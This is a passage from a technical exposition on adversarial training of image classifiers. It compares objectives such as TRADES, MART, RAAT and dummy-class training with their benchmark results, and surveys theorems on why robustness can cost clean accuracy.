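For the natural error, Zhang and colleagues use an older theorem about "classification-calibrated" losses, a family that includes the logistic loss. For these losses, a classifier whose average loss is close to the minimum also has an error rate close to the minimum. A function ψ⁻¹, which is zero at zero and depends on the loss, converts one gap into a limit on the other. Together the two steps give

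R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over X′ within ε of φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ) ]

Here R*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier could reach, R_φ(f) is the average loss on clean inputs, and R*_φ is the lowest possible value of that loss. A classifier is therefore close to the best possible, even under attack, if its loss on clean inputs is low and its score keeps the same sign, by a good margin, at all points near each input.

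Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that its two sides come arbitrarily close for some data distribution and some classifier, but this doesn't guarantee that it is tight for photographs. When they checked it on an easy task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the classifiers' robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice that error. The theorem is more useful as a reason for the form of the loss than as a forecast of robust accuracy.

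### The TRADES loss

For many classes, Zhang and colleagues swap φ for a multi-class loss and drop ψ⁻¹, leaving λ to absorb the difference:

minimise over θ: E[ L(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) · max over X′ within ε of L(f(X), f(X′)) ]

The accuracy term compares the output on the clean image with the label. The boundary term compares the output on the clean image with the output on its worst neighbour. It does not use the label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images. Researchers often write it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

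To see how this differs from PGD training, suppose two networks classify the same image. Both give the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the worst altered version, but on the clean image, network A gives that class 0.9 and network B gives it 0.7.

| Network | Accuracy term | KL divergence | PGD training loss | TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | TRADES, 1/λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9 falls to 0.6) | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
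| B (0.7 falls to 0.6) | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

PGD training computes the same loss for both, because it uses only the 0.6. TRADES gives A the lower loss when 1/λ is 1 and B the lower loss when 1/λ is 6. A heavy weight on the boundary term makes the model less confident on the clean image, but its output changes less when the image is slightly perturbed. On a harder image, the same weight can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

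The training program follows these steps, with the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

1. Take a batch of images and compute the network's output on each.
2. Make a copy of each image and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one step in 255.
3. Take ten gradient steps of size 0.007 that increase the difference between the output on the copy and the output on the original, returning to the budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) after each.
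4. Update the weights to lower the accuracy term on the originals plus 1/λ times the remaining difference.

The noise in step 2 is essential because an attack that started at the original image would never move. The boundary term compares the output on the altered image with the output on the original. This difference is smallest when the two images are identical, so the gradient there is zero. A tiny random shift is enough to give the attack a direction. PGD training can start its attack at the original image because its loss compares the output with the label and normally has a nonzero gradient there.

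### What the weight buys

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of 1/λ and attacked each version with 20-step PGD. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the boundary error that this attack revealed.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.4% |
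| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.1% |

Over the whole range, the boundary error halves and the natural error doubles, from 8.7% to 18.3%. Each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. The final step, from 4 to 5, adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2.

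On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same increase in 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier task. Handwritten digits are far enough apart that the boundary can move away from one class without running into another. They also construct artificial data where the boundary has no such room, so adjusting λ cannot remove the conflict between robust and clean accuracy in general.

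The TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10 also included the wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used. With 1/λ = 1, it reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With 1/λ = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy under attack by less than a quarter of a percentage point in both cases. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES beat the original PGD-trained network (87.30% and 47.04%) on both measures. An entry built on TRADES won a 2018 competition in which attackers could see only a model's predicted labels.

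Early stopping of plain PGD training erased much of that lead, and a recent comparison using a stronger test found a similar result. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks with several objectives, kept the best epoch of each, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. On a ResNet-18, PGD training reached 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, while TRADES with 1/λ = 6 reached 79.67% and 47.62%. On a wider network, PGD training reached 87.49% and 50.96%, and TRADES reached 85.35% and 51.88%. At that setting, TRADES gained about one point of robust accuracy and lost two or three points of clean accuracy. Its lasting contribution is perhaps the adjustable weight, more than any large gain in robustness at a fixed level of clean accuracy.

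### Weighting the terms differently

The boundary term treats all images alike. If the network misclassifies a clean image, the term still pulls the output on the altered copy towards the output on the original, which is wrong. MART, an objective from 2020, changes the loss in two ways:

BCE(p(x′), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities for image x, p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, and β is a fixed weight that corresponds to 1/λ. The label term now applies to the attacked image x′, as in PGD training. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most likely wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the KL term more weight on images that the network gets wrong or barely right. It is 0.1 when the clean image's correct class has probability 0.9, and 0.8 when that probability is 0.2. On the difficult images,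 the label term trains the network to choose the correct class, while the KL term limits how much the attack changes its output.

MART's advantage over plain PGD training depends on the attack. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with MART on CIFAR-10 reached 53.61% accuracy under ten-step PGD, against 51.81% for plain PGD training. Under AutoAttack the two were nearly equal, at 46.70% and 46.74%, and MART's clean accuracy was five points lower, at 77.93%. The wider network showed the same pattern. MART did better on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the wider network gained about one point under AutoAttack and lost about two on clean images. Testing only on CIFAR-10, with the kind of attack used in training, would have made MART look like a clear improvement in robustness.

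Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, study how to weight the clean loss against the worst-case loss. A common approach is to minimise a fixed weighted average of the two, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with equal weights. Xue's group argue that this fails because the gradients of the two losses can point in conflicting directions, and they find, in theory and in experiments, that the conflict grows with the perturbation budget.

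In the linear classifier from the previous section, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't change the sign of the second input number, 0.2, so a larger weight on that number lowers both the clean loss and the worst-case loss. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can change the sign, so a larger weight still lowers the clean loss but raises the worst-case loss. In a fixed average of the two losses, these effects partly cancel.

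Conflict-aware training replaces the fixed share with a factor that changes with the conflict. Xue and colleagues report a consistently better trade-off than with the fixed average, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained network. One of the two kinds of accuracy can still fall when the trade-off improves.

### Do inputs near the boundary need strong attacks?

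Researchers disagree about how training should treat images that the network only barely classifies correctly. Some think these images matter most. GAIRAT (2021) gives more weight to their attacked copies, on the grounds that images near the boundary are the least robust. MAIL, from the same year, also does this but measures closeness to the boundary by the margin between class probabilities, because it found earlier measures unreliable.

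Others argue that full-strength attacks on such images do harm. If an image naturally lies close to another class, some points within ε of it may not belong to its own class. Training the network to label all of those points confidently may make it memorise the image and bend the boundary around it. MMA (2020) therefore adapts the attack budget to each image. TE (2022) discourages overconfident predictions on attacked images by comparing each prediction with an average of earlier ones. Lee and Chung's finding that thousands of training images are too hard for a given network is consistent with this view.

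Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2022, is another method of this kind. Adversarial training can push the boundary further from some images than the budget requires, into regions that belong to neighbouring classes. HAT limits this by adding artificial helper examples with deliberately wrong labels to the training data. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its reported accuracy is 84.90% on clean images and 49.08% under AutoAttack. Both figures are about two points above the PGD baseline in *Robust Alignment*, although different groups trained the two networks.

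HAT's advantage is less clear on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures in 100 classes. Wang and colleagues gathered published results for a ResNet-18 tested with AutoAttack, and ran the PGD baseline themselves.

| Method | Treatment of images near the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Same as the rest | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 58.43% | 17.54% |
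| MAIL | More weight | 60.74% | 22.44% |
| MMA | Adapted budget | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT | Helpers to limit the margin | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| TE | Less confident targets | 56.45% | 26.30% |

Four of the five special treatments raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. TE raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy very slightly. The original papers used different training schedules and refinements, so differences of about a point mean little. GAIRAT's loss of more than seven points in robust accuracy is harder to attribute to those differences, and it is evidence against simply giving these images more weight. But MMA, which takes the opposite approach, lost nearly as much.

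*Robust Alignment* also reports a direct experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The researchers identified the correctly classified images that an attack could flip within 0.8/255, one tenth of the usual budget. During training, they then attacked these images at only that reduced strength, or not at all. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved at the reduced strength. When they weakened the attacks on all the other correctly classified images instead, robustness fell sharply. They concluded that the weight or attack strength given to images near the boundary matters little for robustness.

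This experiment shows less than it seems to. An image within 0.8/255 of the boundary will fail a full-strength attack unless training moves the boundary ten times further away, so the little effect its treatment has on robust accuracy is unsurprising. The group for which strong attacks proved essential also includes images at a fifth or a half of the budget from the boundary, which GAIRAT's supporters would surely call close. The experiment supports sparing the very nearest images from strong attacks, but for the rest it is, if anything, evidence in favour of using them.

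### Smoother change along the attack

Yanyun Wang is the lead author of *Robust Alignment* and of two earlier papers that try to reduce the trade-off. All three use the same figures for the PGD-trained baseline, so their claims are easy to compare.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, attacked a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with 20-step PGD and measured how far the logits moved between each clean image and its altered version. The logits moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. The opposite was true of an ordinary network under random noise. They infer that the network learns the hard images too thoroughly during adversarial training, so that it ignores alterations it could use to place the boundary better.

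A simpler explanation is that the correct class led by only a small margin on these images to begin with, so a small change in the logits was enough to flip the answer. The measurement shows where the boundary lies for the hard images, but it doesn't show that too much training put it there.

Their remedy, RPAT, keeps the PGD training loss and adds a penalty that involves the point halfway between the clean image x and the attacked image x′. If z stands for the logits, the penalty is zero when

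z(halfway point) = ½ · [z(x) + z(x′)]

and it grows with the square of the deviation. The logits may therefore change along the attack, but they should change at an even rate, without a sudden drop near one end.

Wang and Liu added the penalty to four objectives: PGD training, TRADES, MART and consistency training, which makes the network give similar outputs on attacked copies of two random crops or flips of the same image. They tested each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both rose in 20 of the 24 cases. In two of the exceptions, both on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, robust accuracy fell from 47.62% to 47.47% with TRADES and clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44% with MART. Robust accuracy never rose by more than two percentage points. Adding a version of the penalty to ReBAT, a strong 2023 method, raised a wide network's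 clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.25% to 86.76% and its robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%.

*Robust Alignment* extends the idea from the logits to every layer of the network. Its stated aim is for the internal representation to change in proportion to the alteration, as long as the final label stays the same. Its practical method, RAAT, pursues this indirectly through two changes to PGD training. First, it attacks each image at a tenth of the budget. If that produces a wrong answer, the network trains on the weakly attacked image, and otherwise on a fully attacked one. Second, it adds a consistency term to the loss for correctly classified images. RAAT makes two random crops or flips of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. The term encourages the network's output on this blend to match the same blend of its outputs on the two clean versions.

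On CIFAR-10, RAAT raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% on clean images and from 46.74% to 47.94% under AutoAttack. Both gains are larger than the variation between the three training runs. On the wider network, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points and clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. On CIFAR-100, the wider network gained half a point of robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was almost unchanged.

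PGD training is also a weak baseline for a method with a consistency term. Existing consistency training reached 83.42% and 47.72% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and RAAT beat this by less than 0.3 points on each measure, about the spread between runs. The evidence for RAAT is somewhat better when RPAT and RAAT are both built on ReBAT. On a variant of ResNet-18, RAAT reached 82.76% and 51.65%, while the best published figures for the RPAT version are 82.63% and 51.00%.

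The table compares the objectives on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row is the third of Yanyun Wang's methods.

| Objective | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| PGD training with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
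| PGD training with dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% |

### Dummy classes

DUCAT gains six points in clean accuracy and twelve in robust accuracy, much more than the gains in the other rows. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They had trained networks with four different objectives and found that, for more than 80% of test images, a ten-step attack fooled either all four networks or none. Up to 40% of the attacked images fooled all four. They concluded that requiring a network to put an attacked image in the same class as the original is too strict.

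DUCAT doubles the number of outputs from ten to twenty by giving each class a dummy class for its attacked images, so "cat" is paired with "dummy cat". In the last stage of training, the label for a clean cat puts a weight of 0.75 on "cat" and 0.25 on "dummy cat", while the label for an attacked cat puts all its weight on "dummy cat". The loss averages cross-entropy over the clean and attacked images. In use, the program converts an answer of "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that only pushes a cat image into the dummy class doesn't change the final answer.

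Standard attacks such as AutoAttack try to raise any other output above that of the correct class, and training has made the paired dummy the easiest one to raise. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers the correct class and its dummy together. At each step it puts more weight on whichever of the two has the higher score, and it counts an attempt as successful only if the answer is still wrong after the conversion. On the network in the table, robust accuracy fell from 58.61% to 32.01% with 100 steps, and to 29.52% with 1,000 steps and a choice of target classes. Even with three steps, the attack lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did with 4,900.

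The dummy classes made the network much less robust than plain PGD training, which had 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding dummy classes to MART gave 39.83% robust accuracy under the new attack, compared with 46.70% for MART alone under AutoAttack. Adding them to consistency training gave 31.32% under the new attack, compared with 47.72% for consistency training alone under AutoAttack.

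Wang and colleagues had considered attackers who try to get around the dummy classes, and tested a ten-step attack aimed at a randomly chosen class. It did less damage than an ordinary attack. They also assumed that even an attacker with the network's weights does not know which dummy belongs to which class, since the conversion happens outside the network and the developer can shuffle the order. Yu's attack uses the pairing, which this assumption rules out. But an attacker with the weights could probably work out the pairs from a few ordinary pictures, because training puts a quarter of the label weight for a clean cat picture on the matching dummy. An attacker who sees only final labels doesn't need the pairs, because the program converts the network's answer before returning it.

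Dummy classes do improve accuracy on clean images, but they reduce robust accuracy, and TRADES may achieve the same clean accuracy with a smaller loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet-18 trained using TRADES with 1/λ = 0.2 had 89.56% clean accuracy and 37.71% robust accuracy, compared with 88.81% and 29.52% for the dummy classes. The TRADES figure comes from a 20-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack would have lowered it, though for the TRADES network in *Robust Alignment* the gap between a long PGD attack and AutoAttack was only about four points.

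## What theorems say about the cost in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, every robust network described so far has lower clean accuracy than an ordinary network of the same design. Better training might close the gap, or the gap might be a property of the task. Experiments can't easily determine which is true, because a better method could always appear later. Theorists instead specify artificial data exactly and prove what any classifier, or any classifier of a certain kind, can achieve on them. Such a proof can show that robustness must lower accuracy, or that it need not, for data that meet its assumptions. It can't show how many points of accuracy an image classifier must lose, because nobody knows the distribution of photographs well enough to put it into a theorem.

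### One sturdy feature and 10,000 weak ones

The best-known proof that resisting adversarial probing can reduce accuracy is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses artificial data in which each input has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of features. One sturdy feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The weak features are noisy numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. For example, there could be 10,000 of them, each with a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1.

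A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03. The average has the wrong sign only if it differs from its mean by more than three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, shifting each weak feature against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The attacker can't change the sign of the sturdy feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature stays at 95%.

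A cleverer combination of the features doesn't escape the conflict. If p is the reliability of the sturdy feature and the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak ones, Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which meets the bound exactly.

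The factor comes from inputs whose sturdy feature is −1 while the weak features lean towards +1. Without an attack, most of these are positive inputs whose sturdy feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. By shifting the weak features, an attacker can make negative inputs look the same whenever their sturdy feature is right, which happens 95% of the time. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so it must give them the same label. If it labels them negative, it can get 19 attacked negative inputs right for each unattacked positive input it gets wrong.

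More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. But robustness would not reduce accuracy if the sturdy feature were always right, and a budget much smaller than 0.03 would leave the weak features useful. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. This makes the mechanism plausible for real images, though MNIST is the data set on which robustness reduces accuracy least.

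### Classes with no room between them

Zhang and colleagues motivated TRADES with an even simpler example, artificial data in which any shift of the decision boundary misclassifies some points. The input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label alternates between consecutive strips of width ε, so ε = 0.1 gives ten strips.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
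|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strips | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In one example, the two labels alternate in strips so narrow that every input is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that follows the strips is never wrong on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by ε can always change its answer. The lowest possible robust error comes from a classifier that ignores its input.

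The attacker in this example can change an input's true class, which attacks on photographs should not do. Moving an input from 0.05 to 0.15 makes it a genuine member of the other class, but robust error still counts the old label as correct. The conflict also disappears if the strips are wider than 4ε. Labelling a whole strip wrongly removes two boundaries, which reduces robust error by at most 4ε but adds error equal to the strip's width. With strips wider than 4ε, a classifier that follows them therefore has both the lowest natural error and the lowest robust error.

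### Are real classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), including TRADES lead author Hongyang Zhang, examined whether images with different labels are far enough apart to leave room around a classifier's decision boundary. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest two training images with different labels. They left out a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

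| Data set | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

A short proof shows why half the distance matters. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier gives the same answer. The classifier therefore has perfect clean and robust accuracy, and its scores change only gradually near the data. Since half the distance exceeds the usual budget in all four data sets, Yang and colleagues conclude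 that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

The theorem is sound, but the measurement does not fully support this conclusion. The proof requires the distance between whole classes, including images that nobody has collected, while the table gives the distance between classes in a finite sample. Points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart, whether or not their classes overlap. For example, no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, yet a sample from it would easily pass the same test. Two inputs with opposite labels differ by a random amount in each of 10,000 weak features, and the largest difference almost certainly exceeds 3, while a budget of 0.06 requires a separation of only 0.12.

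Yang and colleagues accept that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They expect images that lie close to another class to be too rare to appear in test sets. They note that the classes in the opposing example overlap because its Gaussian features have unlimited tails. They also warn that curated benchmarks may be tidier than real tasks.

People hardly notice changes of 8/255, which is perhaps a better reason to believe that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that a classifier can be robust at human accuracy, and the last few points of accuracy above that level might depend on features that an attacker can reverse.

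If a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training has so far failed to find it. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this failure to overfitting. Their PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.51% of test images. They then added dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN with TRADES at 1/λ = 3, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% on clean images. At least part of the accuracy loss on SVHN therefore came from the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, dropout also improved both measures with TRADES, but with plain PGD training it raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

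### When the classifier is too simple

Nakkiran (2019) proves in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that a robust classifier can exist even when no classifier of the kind developers train is robust. In the main example, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 features, the sum is on average 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, which is easily enough to reverse its sign.

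No linear classifier solves this problem. A classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time, attacked or not. If it uses three features with equal weight, its clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but the attacker can lower the sum by 1.5, so it survives only when all three features agree with the label, which happens 13% of the time. For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

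robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget. As natural error approaches zero, robust error must approach one.

Rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up removes the attacker's changes, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The conflict among linear classifiers therefore came from their form, not from the task. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, rounding does not help, because a weak feature that the attacker has shifted looks like any other noisy number.

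Nakkiran also constructs a task in which robustness requires far more than one extra step of rounding. The input includes one number that reveals the label, which is otherwise extremely hard to compute. An ordinary classifier uses that number, but an attacker can erase it with a small change, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the rest of the input, which takes time exponential in the input's size. Nakkiran considers this exact task unlikely in nature. A milder version seems more realistic, in which an easy but fragile clue lets networks avoid a computation that is too hard for their size. That would be consistent with Mądry and colleagues' observation that small networks fail under PGD training.

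### When there are too few examples

Even when the class of classifiers is rich enough, the learner has only a finite number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning. Their data again consist of two noisy classes with opposite means, but now the learner doesn't know which class has the higher mean on each feature.

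In one example, the data has 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of +1 or −1 in the positive class, the opposite mean in the negative class, and a standard deviation of 5. A learner who sees one labelled positive example can use its values as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but on a new input these errors are as likely to help as to hurt, so they largely cancel and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.25 can make the errors add up by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight, even where that sign is due to noise. Accuracy then drops to about 47%. Averaging four labelled examples halves the noise in the weights and restores accuracy under this attack to more than 99.9%.

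The difference between one example and four is modest, but it grows with the number of features d if the noise also increases so that one example is still only just enough for clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy then grows roughly as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer examples than a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is close to one half, the same as random guessing.

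The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. If the features are binary, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but adding a threshold to each feature reduces the number to one. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a threshold layer gave almost the best robust accuracy known there in 2018 at a budget of 0.1. This may explain why MNIST results transfer so badly to colour photographs.

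Schmidt and colleagues prove that learning a robust classifier can require more data. With enough examples, the averaged classifier is both accurate and robust, so their theorem alone doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how limited data can lower clean accuracy. In linear regression without noise, where the true rule has no error on ordinary or attacked inputs, adding correctly labelled examples can still increase the learned rule's error on ordinary inputs.

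Suppose the true output is the first of three input numbers, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). The learner has one example, (0, 0, 1) with output 0, and chooses the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0, 0). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by 0.5. If the first input number has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

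The extra example was true and ruled out some wrong answers. It did damage because the learner's bias toward small weights put part of the correction on an input feature that varies widely in ordinary data. Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for when the harm outweighs the benefit, which also applies to altered copies of training inputs. The harm disappears if the examples cover every direction.

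Raghunathan and colleagues propose a remedy called robust self-training. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, then uses it to label a large unlabelled collection, and finally trains a robust model on both. The ordinary model's labels keep the robust model from departing from it in ways that affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the robust model's error on ordinary inputs is no larger than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error is the same as its error on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, self-training improved both robust accuracy and accuracy on ordinary inputs compared with adversarial training alone, but the latter stayed below that of an ordinary network.

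If limited data were the only cause, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with very few training images but reduced it with more. Both trends could be parts of one curve. Min and colleagues proved for a simple model that, as the training set grows, the gap first widens and then closes if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker can change the true class. They confirmed this only in simulations, so it is still unknown which kind of attacker a budget of 8/255 represents.

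### Directions that cost accuracy and directions that don't

More recent theory calculates the errors exactly instead of bounding them. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs whose labels come from a hidden set of true weights. In the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow together at a fixed ratio, random fluctuations average out, and a small set of equations gives the natural error and the boundary error. Simulations with 1,000 features already match the predictions well.

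The attacker in this model can be stronger in some directions than in others, and the loss of accuracy depends on how those directions relate to the label. If brightness has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a cat, a classifier can ignore brightness without losing accuracy. For attacks concentrated on such irrelevant directions, Tanner and colleagues find that strong enough adversarial training reduces the boundary error to zero without a loss of accuracy. But the classifier needs the directions along the true weights to get clean inputs right. For attacks along those directions, there is a single best training budget, and training against a stronger attacker than that increases even the robust error.

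The effect of adversarial training also depends on how much the features differ. When all features have the same variance and the same exposure to attack, and examples are plentiful, adversarial training changes neither natural error nor boundary error. When one group of features is robust and another is fragile, protecting the fragile group more strongly lowers boundary error but raises natural error. Robust error falls overall when the attack budget is small enough.

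Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, extend the calculation to penalties on large weights. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, so the matching penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. With few examples and a large budget, this penalty gives lower robust error than the more common squared ℓ2 penalty does, even when each is tuned to its best strength. With little data, almost all of the advantage is in the boundary error. At one example per feature, the best penalty changes smoothly from ℓ2 to ℓ1 as the budget grows. The error caused by a poor choice of penalty can therefore be mistaken for an unavoidable effect of making a classifier robust. Goodfellow and colleagues found an ℓ1 penalty harmful on MNIST, but they used it instead of adversarial training, while this result is for the two combined.

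A cost can remain even with the best penalty, unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier. If the two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means, independent features and an attacker limited in ℓ2 distance, the classifier with the lowest robust error gives feature i the weight

w_i = μ_i / (λ_i + τ)

Here μ_i is the feature's mean and λ_i its variance. The number τ is zero without an attacker and rises with the attacker's budget. If one feature is sturdy, with mean 1 and variance 1, and another is small but very consistent, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025, then τ is about 0.96 for an attacker with a budget of 0.5.

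| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | About 0% |
| Best under attack | 0.51 and 0.10 | 84.6% | 69.5% |

Without an attacker, the best weight for the consistent feature is 40 times that for the sturdy one. Under attack, that large weight makes the classifier vulnerable, because a small change to the feature changes the score a lot.

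Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses this formula, which earlier researchers had derived, to ask whether robustness carries over to new tasks. The model is a linear transformer, a version of the network design behind large language models, simplified to make it easier to analyse. It trains on T different Gaussian tasks against an attacker. Then, with its weights fixed, it receives N unaltered, labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies a query that may have been attacked. Kumano proves that if the model has enough layers, its robust error exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N). With ordinary pretraining, the robust error stays above that value however much data the model gets, except in the simplest tasks.

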